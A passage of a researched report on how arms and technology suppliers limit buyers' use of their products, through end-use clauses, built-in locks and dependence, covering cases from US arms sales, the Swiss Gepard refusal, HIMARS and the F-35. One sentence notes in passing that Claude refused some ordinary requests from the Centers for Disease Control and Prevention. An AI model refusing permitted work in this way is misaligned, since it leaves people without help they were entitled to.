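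The Pentagon paid at a time when it was increasing its strikes on Iran and no other company offered a comparable network. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Reuters that SpaceX "certainly has the U.S. government over the barrel". He thought SpaceX had more leverage than a traditional contractor because it also has a large commercial market. Only about a fifth of SpaceX's revenue comes from the US government.

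When the story appeared on 26 May, Musk called it "false" and the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called it "wrong", but neither identified a specific mistake. The main figures are probably right. Jeans had two sources familiar with the talks and had seen Pentagon documents, and the Pentagon had earlier declined to comment on the price increase. Musk added that someone had improperly used the civilian Starlink system for military purposes, and he blamed "the company", presumably the drone's maker, and not the Pentagon. If he was right, some drones may have flown on commercial terms at first, and the higher price would partly reflect a move to the military service. TWZ understood the increase that way, whereas Jeans describes an argument over which subscription tier applied.

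In either case, a rule that Musk had presented as a ban was negotiable. The Pentagon could use SpaceX's service on an attack drone if it had the right contract and paid the right price. That makes the limit more like a software license's cap on users than like the two bans over which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in the same weeks. SpaceX had a fair commercial argument that a customer using an expensive service should pay for it. Its timing was harder to defend, because the Pentagon had little chance to compare offers while it was fighting a war with drones that already carried SpaceX's terminals.

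Some officials remained unhappy, including the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg. During a ceasefire in April, Pentagon officials raised the issue of price again with Terrence O'Shaughnessy, the retired general who runs SpaceX's defence business. By late May the Pentagon was considering more than 3,500 further Starshield subscriptions, only 100 of them on the aviation plan. It was also arguing with SpaceX over a service that would connect Iranian citizens' phones directly to satellites. SpaceX had proposed charging up to $500 million to start the service and $100 million a month to run it.

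The Pentagon office that buys commercial satellite service said it was working to find competitors to SpaceX. This will take time, and the Pentagon was meanwhile becoming more dependent on the company. On the day the Reuters story came out, the US Space Force announced a $2.29 billion agreement with SpaceX for a military data network in orbit.

Using fewer terminals may be easier. TWZ points out that a few drones with satellite links can relay instructions to the rest of a swarm over short-range radio, and that the Pentagon is already adding software that lets LUCAS drones coordinate with each other. A LUCAS can also fly to fixed coordinates without a satellite link. SpaceX then can't switch it off, but the operator also can't redirect it or call off the strike.

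## Do end-use clauses in arms sales bind the buyer?

A country that sells a missile usually can't disable it afterwards, so it relies on the buyer's promises in an end-use clause. Buyers generally ask the seller before they transfer weapons to others, but their promises about how they will use the weapons have been much harder to enforce. The United States, the world's largest arms exporter, has gone decades without formally finding that a buyer broke such a promise.

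Private companies also write end-use terms, but in arms sales the conditions usually come from a state. The Pentagon helps sell weapons on the condition that foreign armies use them only for purposes American law allows, yet it objected when Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses of Claude.

### What does a buyer of American weapons promise?

Section 4 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 limits how buyers may use American weapons. *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* (Grimmett, 2012), a history for the US Congress, lists the permitted uses as internal security, legitimate self-defence, regional defence arrangements that fit the UN Charter, and peace operations that the United Nations has requested. Armies in poorer countries may also use the weapons to build public works.

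Section 3 of the US Arms Export Control Act requires the buyer to agree not to use the weapons for anything other than the agreed purposes, or transfer them to anyone else, unless the president consents. A sales agreement can permit fewer uses than section 4. If one allowed helicopters only for drug patrols, the buyer could break it by sending them against an invading army, even though section 4 permits self-defence. Since November 1999, new agreements have also had to give the US government the right to verify credible reports of misuse.

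A buyer that commits a "substantial violation" loses American credits, loan guarantees and new sales, and it doesn't receive the weapons it has already ordered. A violation can be substantial because of the number of weapons involved or because of its consequences.

This cut-off isn't automatic, though. A president who receives information that a substantial violation "may have occurred" has to report it to Congress, but doesn't have to decide whether it did. The buyer loses eligibility only if the president determines in writing that the violation occurred, or if Congress passes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Even after finding a violation, the president can keep cash sales and deliveries going by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security. The buyer can regain eligibility once the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts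 an assurance that it won't happen again.

Officials also have milder powers that require no finding. The United States can suspend or cancel a government-to-government sale in "unusual or compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires it, and the State Department can revoke a company's export licence without notice. The American government can therefore withdraw from weapons sales, much as it can from weapons purchases.

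### What do the inspectors check?

*Transfer of Defense Articles* (Arabia, Lucas and Vassalotti, 2023) describes two monitoring programmes. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that foreign governments buy through the US government, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that American companies sell directly under an export licence. In fiscal year 2022, the government sales came to about $52 billion. The State Department licensed about $154 billion of commercial sales, though companies don't deliver everything they have a licence for.

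By law, monitoring should give "reasonable assurance" that buyers are following American requirements on the use, transfer and security of the weapons. In practice, inspectors mostly check custody. For sensitive items such as shoulder-fired missiles, Golden Sentry staff visit the buyer's stores, compare serial numbers with delivery records and inspect the locks and fences. Blue Lantern staff, who usually work from an embassy, may check before a sale that the named customer exists and placed the order, and after shipment that the goods arrived.

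These checks are good at catching theft and resale, but much worse at catching misuse. If an inspector finds 90 missiles in a store that should hold 100, the army can account for the missing ten with a record showing that it fired them, whether they hit tanks or an apartment building. To learn what they hit, the US government needs intelligence, journalists or the buyer's own account. Even with a legal right to inspect, a government may see little more of how soldiers use a weapon than Anthropic saw of how the Pentagon used Claude.

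### How has the United States responded to suspected misuse?

According to Grimmett, neither a president nor Congress formally determined between the 1976 revision of the law and 2012 that a buyer had committed a substantial violation. Neither seems to have done so since. The government did use its milder powers in several disputes. The two earliest began under the law that the 1976 act replaced.

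| Buyer and disputed use | American measure | End of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey, intervention in Cyprus, July 1974 | Embargo by Congress on sales, credits and deliveries, continuously in force from February 1975 and looser from October 1975 | September 1978 |
| Indonesia, intervention in East Timor, December 1975 | Hold on new contracts, while equipment already on order kept arriving | July 1976 |
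| Israel, air raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, June 1981 | Suspension of deliveries of 14 F-16 and two F-15 fighters | August 1981 |
| Argentina, occupation of the Falkland Islands, April 1982 | Suspension of deliveries promised before October 1978 | September 1982 |
| Israel, cluster bombs in Lebanon, summer 1982 | Ban on new exports of cluster bombs | November 1988 |

Most of these measures were short or partial. Israel received all its fighters after a delay of about ten weeks. The Indonesian hold did not cover weapons already on their way, and the suspension against Argentina ended about three months after Argentina lost the war. In 1978 and again in 1979, the Carter administration reported that Israel "may" have broken its agreement in Lebanon, but imposed no suspension.

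The Turkish embargo was by far the broadest. President Ford opposed it and twice used waivers to delay it. Turkey responded by halting American operations at bases on its soil, and its troops were still in Cyprus when President Carter ended the embargo. An embargo on an ally can therefore hurt the supplier considerably without changing the buyer's behavior.

Sometimes a president decided the buyer had kept its promise. In 1976 the State Department concluded that Israel had acted within its agreement when it used American equipment to rescue hostages at Entebbe, in Uganda. In 1985 Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Tunisia. The Reagan administration said the raid "cannot be condoned" but called it "understandable as an expression of self-defense", a reading of self-defence that would rule out few uses.

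### Cluster bombs in Lebanon

A cluster bomb opens in the air and scatters many bomblets over a wide area, so it is especially dangerous in towns. Israel had American cluster bombs when it invaded Lebanon in June 1982, and it had made two sets of promises that applied to them.

In a 1952 agreement, Israel made a general promise to use American equipment only for internal security, legitimate self-defence, the defence of its region or UN security measures, and not to commit aggression against any other state. Grimmett points out that the agreement didn't define self-defence or aggression.

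Israel had also accepted conditions for cluster bombs in the 1970s. The two governments kept the text secret, but later press accounts describe a promise to use them only against organised Arab armies and clearly defined military targets, in wars like those of 1967 and 1973. These conditions were much more specific than the 1952 promise, but they still left room for argument in Lebanon. Israel was fighting both Syrian troops, who belonged to an organised Arab army, and the PLO, which had positions in and around Beirut, where a military target such as a gun position could be in a street full of civilians.

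Israel was accused of dropping cluster bombs on civilian targets, including during the siege of Beirut. On 15 July 1982 the Reagan administration determined that Israel "may" have violated the 1952 agreement, and a House committee held the first of two days of hearings, partly behind closed doors. Four days later the administration announced it would allow no new cluster bomb exports to Israel.

The ban lasted more than six years. It covered only cluster bombs and left Israel with those it already had, so it could do little for people in Beirut during the siege. The administration lifted it in November 1988 without ever determining whether Israel had broken its promise. The dispute resumed after the 2006 war in Lebanon. In January 2007 the State Department told Congress that Israel may have violated its cluster bomb agreements during that war.

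The 1982 case is still the best American example of a supplier enforcing a limit on how a buyer fought. The US government chose a penalty that matched the complaint and kept it in place for years with little harm to the alliance, but it could do this only by leaving the facts unsettled.

### What did NSM-20 add?

In February 2024, during Israel's war in Gaza, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025) explains that it required "credible and reliable" written assurances from countries receiving American weapons. A country had to promise to use the weapons in accordance with the laws of war and not to arbitrarily obstruct humanitarian aid in any area where it used them. The State Department and the Pentagon then had to assess for Congress whether recipients had used American weapons unlawfully.

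Israel gave its assurances in March, and the administration's report followed in May. An advocacy group posted online what it described as a copy. According to that copy, it was "reasonable to assess" that Israeli forces had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with the laws of war "or with established best practices for mitigating civilian harm". Because of the "or", this wasn't necessarily a finding of a breach of law, since falling short of best practice isn't one. In the report, the administration also accepted Israel's assurances as credible, so deliveries could continue.

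The administration did hold up one shipment of weapons, but that decision didn't depend on the assurances. In May it confirmed that it had paused a shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs because it feared Israel would use them in the crowded city of Rafah. It later released the smaller bombs and kept the larger ones under review until Biden left office. Secretary of State Antony Blinken argued that Israel's operation in Rafah showed restraint compared with its original plans. If he was right, the pause may have had some effect, along with other American pressure. Meanwhile the administration kept approving large sales, and in August it notified Congress of possible sales to Israel worth more than $20 billion.

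Congress mostly pushed for fewer conditions. In January 2024 the Senate voted 72 to 11 to set aside a resolution demanding a report on Israel's human rights practices. In May the House voted 224 to 187 for a bill that would have barred the administration from using certain funds to withhold weapons.

President Trump released the 2,000-pound bombs in January 2025, and his administration withdrew NSM-20 the following month. The withdrawal didn't need a vote because the memorandum was a presidential policy, not a statute. The Arms Export Control Act still applies, so buyers still make the older, vaguer promises. In the year or so it lasted, NSM-20 improved the wording of the promise and forced officials to write down what they thought had happened, but the same people as before decided how to respond.

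### The Gepard ammunition

Switzerland enforced its end-use clause against Germany. Germany gave Ukraine dozens of German-made Gepard anti-aircraft tanks to shoot down Russian drones, and wanted to send about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made 35 mm ammunition for them. Buyers of Swiss arms had to sign a declaration that they wouldn't re-export them without permission, so Germany asked Switzerland, which refused.

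The Gepard's two guns together fire about 1,100 rounds a minute, so the whole consignment would have lasted a single vehicle only around 11 minutes of continuous fire. The Swiss government refused anyway, on 3 June 2022. SECO's *Ukraine* (2022), a statement from the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, gives two reasons. Neutrality law requires Switzerland to treat both sides in a war equally, and the country's War Materiel Act rules out exports to a state in an international armed conflict. Switzerland gave Denmark the same answer about 22 armoured vehicles.

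Germany's defence minister, Christine Lambrecht, asked again in October. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss economics minister, replied on 3 November that the legal situation hadn't changed, according to EAER's *No approval for the transfer of Swiss war materiel to Ukraine* (2022). The Swiss news site Swissinfo reports that Robert Habeck, then Germany's vice chancellor, said he couldn't understand the decision. Switzerland also refused requests from Spain and the Netherlands to pass on Swiss weapons.

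The Swiss position allowed an exception for parts. In the June decision, the government let Swiss companies keep sending parts to arms makers in Germany and Italy, even if the finished weapons might reach Ukraine. For those two countries, it usually required that the Swiss parts make up less than half of the product's value. A Swiss firm could therefore help make an anti-aircraft weapon for Ukraine, even though Germany couldn't give Ukraine the Swiss cartridges it already owned.

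Germany got around the Swiss refusal by buying new ammunition. In February 2023 it ordered 300,000 rounds from the German arms company Rheinmetall, about 24 times as many as it had asked Switzerland to release. Janes, a defence publisher, puts the contract at €168 million, or €560 a round. At that price the disputed rounds would have been worth about €7 million.

According to Rheinmetall's own account, *Made in Germany* (2023), the tools for making the original ammunition no longer existed, so engineers modified 35 mm rounds designed for an infantry fighting vehicle. They then had to get the Gepard's 1960s fire control system to recognise them. Rheinmetall built a new production line in Germany and arranged its suppliers to keep the Swiss share of the work as small as possible, although some of the experts who helped were in Switzerland. The first shipment left in September 2023, 15 months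 after the first Swiss refusal. Janes later reported that most of the order had arrived and the rest was due in 2025.

The clause therefore blocked the 12,400 rounds but didn't keep Gepard ammunition from Ukraine for long. It delayed Ukraine's supply and gave Switzerland's best customer a reason to make its own ammunition.

### What did the refusal cost Switzerland?

Swiss arms exports fell by 27% in 2023, from 955 million francs to 696.8 million. Critics blamed the block on re-exports, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Swiss weapons exports plunge as neutral stance hurts trade* (2024). Reuters' *Swiss arms exports fall as government mulls looser curbs after Ukraine war* (2025) reports that exports fell another 5% in 2024, to 665 million francs. In another Reuters report, Revill quoted a supporter of looser rules as saying that neighbouring countries "no longer buy from us".

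That was an exaggeration. Germany was still the biggest customer in 2023. According to Swissinfo, unusually large orders from Qatar and Denmark had inflated the 2022 figure, so part of the fall would have happened anyway. In 2025 exports jumped by 43% to 948 million francs, and Germany alone spent 386 million. Swissinfo's *Swiss Arms Exports Jump as European Defense Spending Booms* says that foreign buyers had shunned Swiss arms for two years because of the re-export block, and that some companies moved production abroad to get around the rules. The block did hurt the industry, which makes up 0.18% of Swiss exports, but the damage seems to have been more a loss of potential growth than a collapse.

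In December 2025, the Swiss parliament decided to loosen the law, and opponents forced a referendum. On 29 November 2026, 54.3% of voters approved the change, according to Xinhua's *Swiss voters agree to ease war materiel export rules* (2026). Parmelin, by then Switzerland's president, welcomed the result and said the arms industry couldn't survive on its home market alone. Opponents feared that Swiss weapons would end up in war zones.

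Under the new article 18 of the Assemblée fédérale's *Loi fédérale sur le matériel de guerre* (2026), the Swiss government no longer has to demand a non-re-export declaration every time, but may do so when foreign policy, neutrality or security requires one. The government still has to set a starting date, and Bernet (2026) notes in *Die Schweiz lockert Regeln für Rüstungsexport* that nobody yet knows exactly how the rules will work in practice.

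It isn't clear that a request like Germany's would now succeed. Keaten's *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (2026) explains that direct deliveries to Ukraine remain illegal. The Social Democratic party (SP Schweiz, 2025), which opposed the reform, predicted that the government would keep refusing re-exports to Ukraine on neutrality grounds. Before the vote, Journal21's commentary *Verunglücktes Kriegsmaterialgesetz* (2026) complained that the reform was meant to let other countries send Swiss weapons to Ukraine but ended up excluding Ukraine because the right-wing SVP objected. However, a country that buys Swiss ammunition in future without signing a declaration won't need Swiss permission to re-export it.

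The reform also limits how buyers use the arms. According to the Federal Council's *Export control exemptions to apply to all EU and EFTA states* (2026), a partner state at war will be able to receive Swiss arms if it doesn't use them in that war. The list of partner states grew from 25 to 36 during 2026. The change could matter to the United States, which is on the list. Earlier in 2026 the Swiss government stopped authorising new arms exports there because of the war in Iran, as Swissinfo's *Swiss government suspends arms exports to US* reports. But the new promise will be very hard to check, unlike the one it replaces, because Switzerland doesn't inspect weapons after delivery to partner states.

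### Why is enforcement rare?

The American and Swiss clauses require different things of the buyer. Under the Swiss clause, Germany had to answer a yes-or-no question before it acted, and if Swiss cartridges had turned up in Ukraine, their markings could have revealed the breach. The American clause, a promise to fight only in self-defence, requires a judgment about a war already under way. The buyer usually has the best evidence and every reason to describe its conduct as defensive.

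Alliances make enforcement harder still. Countries tend to sell weapons to their allies, and making a formal finding under the Arms Export Control Act would mean accusing an ally of breaking its word and putting its entire supply of American weapons at risk. Presidents are probably less willing to make a finding because the penalty is so severe, especially as they can suspend a shipment without one. So the lack of findings since 1976 is weaker evidence than it looks. The suspensions are better evidence, and they show that the United States objects fairly often but rarely keeps up its objections for long.

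Defenders of end-use clauses can reply that most of their effect is invisible, because nobody records the air strikes a government decides against. There is good evidence that the clauses influence transfers to other countries. Germany, Denmark, Spain and the Netherlands all asked Switzerland for permission for such transfers. In January 2023 Poland formally asked Germany before sending German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine, although its prime minister had said it might send them without permission.

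Limits on use can also work. For more than two years, the United States gave Ukraine weapons on the understanding that it wouldn't fire them into Russia. Ukraine publicly opposed the limit but largely complied until Washington relaxed it in May 2024 and again that November. The Pentagon had also reportedly altered some rocket launchers before delivery, so it wasn't relying entirely on Ukraine's word.

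Ukraine had an unusually strong reason to comply, because it couldn't keep fighting for long without the next American shipment and had to assume that Washington might withhold it. Israel also depended on American weapons, but it had less reason to take such a threat seriously. One earlier suspension had ended within ten weeks, and in 2024 the House voted to stop the president from withholding arms at all.

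## Can the limit be built into the weapon?

A supplier that doubts a buyer's promise can build the limit into the weapon. The strictest version is a lock that only the supplier can open. A manufacturer can also set a fixed limit, such as a maximum speed, or remove the weapon's ability to fire a particular missile. The loosest version is an unlocked weapon that needs parts, software and data the supplier can stop sending.

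### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In a war, allied pilots would drop some of them, but only after the United States authorised it. Until then the bombs stay in American custody, and each has a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use.

The locks date from the early 1960s, when the United States was spreading nuclear weapons among NATO forces. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, President Kennedy wondered whether American control of these weapons "actually conformed to law". Officials worried that an ally might seize one, or that a mentally ill soldier might try to fire one. Kennedy held back weapons from allies until plans for the locks were under way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the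 American armed services, objected that no single device could make a weapon both safer and quicker to use.

On 6 June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands (*National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*). Another option, described in a memo reproduced in the same document, was to lock only the weapons meant for allied forces. Kennedy's decision to include American units probably made the locks easier for allies to accept.

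An older arrangement, dual-key control, gave each country a veto. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, British crews operated American Thor missiles in England, and a launch required one key from a British officer and another from an American. The National Security Archive's documents show that Italy's government also asked for "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory.

Nuclear sharing is the clearest case of armed forces accepting a supplier's veto over a particular use, and they have accepted it for more than 60 years. But the allies aren't really buyers. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at the London think tank RUSI, told the House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee that the bombs remain American weapons until the United States hands them over in a war (*The UK's future relationship with the US*, 2025).

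### Speed and altitude limits in navigation receivers

A satellite navigation receiver that guides a hiker could also help guide a ballistic missile, which flies much higher and faster than an airliner. The US Munitions List, which covers military exports, therefore used to include any receiver designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 km) and at 1,000 knots (about 1,850 km/h) or more. Manufacturers that wanted to sell their receivers freely designed them to stop giving a position beyond those limits.

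The rule made receivers without a cut-off harder to export, though it didn't require manufacturers to install one. Most manufacturers had no customers who needed to navigate at the speed of a missile, so they had little reason to leave it out.

The Commerce Department's current control list sets a speed threshold of 600 metres per second (2,160 km/h) for receivers designed for airborne use. The figure comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, describes the regime's aim as limiting the spread of weapons of mass destruction by controlling the technology that could deliver them.

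The cut-off works no matter who holds the receiver, much like the speed cap that SpaceX used against Russian drones, but it can also block harmless uses. The old rule applied only to receivers that could exceed both figures at once, but some manufacturers made theirs shut off when either was exceeded. Such a receiver can stop working on a research balloon 30 km up, even though the balloon drifts far more slowly than any missile.

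### HIMARS and Taurus

The United States began sending Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher, in June 2022. The rockets it supplied could reach about 80 km. HIMARS can normally also fire ATACMS missiles, which have a range of up to 300 km, but Washington refused to send any.

In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing American officials, that the Pentagon had secretly altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers so that they couldn't fire long-range ATACMS missiles. LB.ua's *US modifies HIMARS provided to Ukraine so that they don't handle long-range* (2022) summarises the report and says the aim was to reduce the risk of a wider war with Russia. The German broadcaster DW adds that the launchers couldn't have fired the missiles even if Ukraine had obtained them from another supplier. Ukraine had by then received 20 launchers, and the Pentagon had sent or promised 38, according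 to TWZ's *Ukrainian HIMARS Can’t Fire Long Range ATACMS Missiles*.

The alteration added to Ukraine's promise not to fire American weapons into Russia, which Ukraine had kept, according to Newser's *US Tweaked the Weapons It Gave Ukraine*. It was stronger but less precise than the promise, because it also ruled out long-range strikes on Russian bases in occupied Crimea, which the promise allowed. This made little difference to Ukraine at the time, since it had no ATACMS to fire.

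In November 2024 the Biden administration changed its policy and allowed Ukraine to use ATACMS missiles against targets in Russia, DW reports. By then the United States must have either undone the alteration or provided launchers without it.

Germany discussed a more selective limit for Taurus, a cruise missile with a range of more than 500 km that fighter jets launch. Chancellor Olaf Scholz feared that Ukraine would use it against targets in Russia. DW reported that in August 2023 a source confirmed to Reuters that the government was talking to the manufacturer, MBDA, about changing the missile's programming. The German magazine Spiegel reported that the defence ministry had asked for a limit on the targets users could program (cited in Ukrainska Pravda, 2023). Scholz wouldn't approve delivery until he was convinced that the change worked. Industry sources thought the change was feasible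 but would take several weeks.

Another account, WHBL's *Germany in talks with MBDA over delivery of cruise missiles to Ukraine* (2023), describes limiting the missiles' range, which experts considered very easy to do. Because parts of Russia are close to the front line, a shorter range would still have left some Russian territory within reach, whereas a restriction on targets could have excluded all of it.

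Germany has repeatedly refused to send its Taurus missiles, citing the danger to targets in Russia, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Germany will develop upgraded Taurus missiles*. In principle, a built-in limit can persuade a nervous government to supply a weapon it would otherwise keep, but it evidently wasn't enough in this case.

### Britain's fight for control of the F-35

The F-35 fighter, originally called the Joint Strike Fighter, is the most important case of control through dependence. Several allies helped pay for its development. Britain committed $2 billion in 2001, according to BBC News' *US and UK clash over fighter jet* (2006). In 2005 Britain told the United States that it needed the technology to maintain and upgrade the aircraft.

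In March 2006 Paul Drayson, the British minister for defence procurement, went to Washington and threatened to cancel the purchase of 150 aircraft. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Britain wanted full access to the software, because without it the Americans would effectively control the jets and could have them "switched off" without warning. American export rules would also be a serious problem for a squadron at war, because a British request for almost anything involving American technology could take 20 days or more to approve.

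Drayson said that Britain had a "Plan B" but wouldn't describe it. Observers guessed that it meant buying the French Rafale or a naval version of the European Typhoon. The threat was awkward for Britain too, because it was planning two aircraft carriers around the F-35.

On 26 May 2006 President Bush and Prime Minister Blair agreed that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade, employ and maintain the aircraft. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006) called this "operational sovereignty" and left the details for later. But that December the House of Commons Defence Committee urged the government not to sign the next agreement unless it received the necessary guarantees within the month, FlightGlobal reported. Britain had already spent £560 million on the programme.

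Drayson signed the agreement on 12 December, after receiving what he called the necessary assurances on technology transfer. Britain wouldn't have to go back to Washington each time it wanted to use the aircraft, according to *Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (2006). He kept some leverage because the agreement didn't commit Britain to buying any jets, as DefenceTalk (2006) pointed out.

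The assurances didn't include the source code, the program text that engineers need to change the software freely. In 2009 the American official in charge of the programme's international affairs said no partner would get it, and that the United States would instead set up a facility to develop the software and send out upgrades. *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) presents this as reopening a dispute that Bush and Blair had settled. The British defence ministry replied calmly that it had the data it needed for now and expected to receive the rest.

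Britain also wanted its own laboratory for reprogramming the aircraft. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, says the United States finally refused in 2009 because it judged that its partners were committed by then. If he is right, Britain's threat to leave was useful mainly while it could still leave easily.

Britain did get more than most buyers. Britain and Australia share a laboratory in the United States where they can write much of their own mission data, the files that hold the aircraft's information on enemy radars and air defences. Bronk told the Lords committee that they have more freedom there than Norway and Italy have in theirs. This is a reasonable compromise between close allies, but it means that Britain's operational sovereignty is supported by a laboratory on American soil.

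TWZ describes Israel as the only country allowed to fly its F-35s outside the American logistics network, install its own software and do the deepest level of maintenance independently. It still has to get spare parts from abroad.

### The "kill switch" claims

Drayson's fear of a remote off switch returned in March 2025, after the Trump administration abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Joachim Schranzhofer, a spokesman for the German arms company Hensoldt, told the newspaper Bild that the F-35's "kill switch" was more than a rumour (*Can the US turn off European weapons?*, 2025). His remark worried people in Germany, which had ordered 35 of the jets.

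Official denials followed quickly. General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, said that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". In a statement republished in Lockheed Martin's *Switzerland Can Use the F-35A Independently*, the Swiss defence department said that the aircraft could not be blocked remotely and that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 office said, "There is no kill switch." Breaking Defense (2025) noted that two American allies had just said publicly that they were reconsidering their fighter plans.

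All of these denials came from the seller or from governments that had already chosen the aircraft, so sceptics could discount them. Bronk gave the Lords committee a better reason to doubt that a hidden switch exists. It would be an enormous weakness for the American air force, he said, because an enemy that discovered it could use it against American jets. Neither he nor TWZ had found evidence of one.

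In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, claimed on the radio that the F-35's software could be "jailbroken" if necessary. According to The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026), the claim is impossible to verify from outside. The F-35 is the Netherlands' only fighter, so Tuinman had a strong political reason to reassure people.

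In October, Ukrainian forces found that SpaceX's Starshield terminals lost their connection above about 160 km/h. Musk said that the American military and ultimately the president decided such limits, while Trump denied ordering this one. Kauffmann (2026) took the episode as a warning to Canada in *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, and Marinero (2026) also connected it to the F-35 in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*. The comparison is a fair warning about dependence but weak evidence that the F-35 has an off switch. A satellite terminal is useless without the operator's live service, whereas an F-35 can fly for some time without American support.

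### How could Washington restrict the F-35 without a switch?

Suppose an air force wants to use its F-35s in a war that the United States opposes, and the United States stops supporting the jets. They could still take off the next morning. The first problem would be their mission data, which they use to recognise threats and plot the routes where enemy radars are least likely to detect them.

This data goes out of date quickly. Bronk told the Lords committee that Russia alone operates more than 40 types of military radar, whose signals often change weekly or monthly. Somebody has to record each new signal, work out which radar produced it and write an update that lets the aircraft identify the radar and perhaps jam it. Few countries can do all this themselves. A pilot without updates could still fly the mission but would be more likely to be shot down.

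The next problem is maintenance. Lockheed Martin and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, hold key data rights, and many of the aircraft's electronic boxes are sealed units that must return to designated facilities for repair. The air force could use up its stock of parts and then strip some jets to keep others flying. It would also lose the American-run network that manages maintenance and loads the mission data. Bronk called this a possible "soft" kill switch, which could make the fleet very difficult to operate in the medium term.

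The American armed forces struggle to keep their own F-35s ready even with full support. Only 25% of the fleet could perform all its missions in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO figures reported in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (Scanlon, 2026). A country without that support would presumably do much worse.

The Swiss statement is therefore accurate but incomplete. Switzerland can use its jets without asking anyone, but it probably could not use them in a long war against American wishes. In the same statement, the Swiss conceded that complete independence would require developing their weapons entirely at home, which they called unrealistic.

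Bronk doubts that this dependence should be Britain's main worry. If the United States were trying to stop Britain from fighting, he argues, it would also withhold munitions, satellite support and help with electronic warfare, and Britain couldn't fight a serious war without them. He would rather spend money on the jobs that Europe expects American forces to do, such as destroying Russian air defences.

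Sophy Antrobus of King's College London, who gave evidence with him, thought the United States would also hurt itself by cutting off a partner, because the programme is so interwoven. British factories produce about 15% of the F-35. But Turkish companies were major suppliers too, and the United States still expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019, after it bought Russian air defence missiles, and did not deliver the jets Turkey had paid for.

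### Locks compared with promises

A lock avoids most of the difficulties with end-use clauses. It takes effect before the forbidden use, so nobody has to find out afterwards what happened or accuse an ally of breaking its word. It also needs no court to enforce it, because a locked rocket launcher can't fire the forbidden missile.

But the supplier has to decide in advance what to block, and it may decide badly. Ukraine's launchers couldn't fire ATACMS at a legitimate target in Crimea, just as Claude refused some ordinary requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. A commander who needs an exception can phone the supplier and ask it to waive a promise, but changing a weapon may take weeks.

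A lock can also damage trust, especially if it is secret. The reported alteration suggested that the supplier doubted Ukraine would keep its word. The buyer may also wonder what else the supplier has changed, and no denial can fully settle that question if the buyer isn't allowed to read the software.

### Have buyers turned to other suppliers?

Some countries have turned away from American fighters, though the evidence is mixed. Business AM's *F-35* (2026), a Belgian report from October, finds that some countries are choosing Sweden's Gripen because of concerns about national sovereignty, and that others are developing next-generation fighters without the United States. Canada was still debating the F-35 and the Gripen that month.

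Broader figures are consistent with this. *European NATO nations reduce reliance on US arms imports* (Ruitenberg, 2026) cites data from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks arms transfers, showing that European governments are spending more on weapons from South Korea, France and Israel. But many of these orders must predate the kill switch scare, and a buyer may choose another supplier for price or faster delivery. The link to American control is clearer for satellites. *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes European countries hurrying to build their own systems after the United States restricted access to satellite data during recent crises.

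Switzerland shows how hard it is to separate motives. In March 2026 it said it expected to buy 30 F-35s instead of 36, citing an American price rise. It also said it wanted a second long-range air defence system, preferably from Europe, according to AFP's *Swiss eyeing fewer F-35 fighter jets due to US price hike* (2026). Defence Industry Europe's *Poll shows majority of Swiss oppose purchase of F-35A Lightning II fighter* reports that about 81% of respondents in Swiss surveys in 2025 viewed the F-35 purchase negatively, yet the government has reaffirmed it.

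Britain is developing its next fighter with Italy and Japan. The UK Government has called the programme key to keeping national sovereignty in combat air. Bronk thinks the main motive was to preserve Britain's aircraft industry, and that distrust of the second Trump administration only strengthened a decision Britain had already made. Cost also mattered, and he expects each of the next American fighters to cost at least $310 million.

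Buyers have also threatened to leave before and then stayed. Insinna found two such cases in Pentagon documents (*Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't*, 2019). Foreign F-35 fleets are still growing, according to Shephard's *F-35 aircraft costs come under pressure as global fleets expand*, and Antrobus expects about 700 F-35s in Europe by the 2030s. No European manufacturer offers an equivalent. Bronk has estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to build a credible force without the F-35.

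## What happened when technology companies refused or cut off military customers?

Several technology companies have refused military or intelligence work, or cut off a customer, after they or their employees objected to what the customer was doing. These companies' motives are closer to Anthropic's than are those of a chip maker avoiding lawsuits or a fighter manufacturer protecting its designs. They usually learned how their technology was being used from outsiders, often long after the use had begun.

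### Parts for landmines

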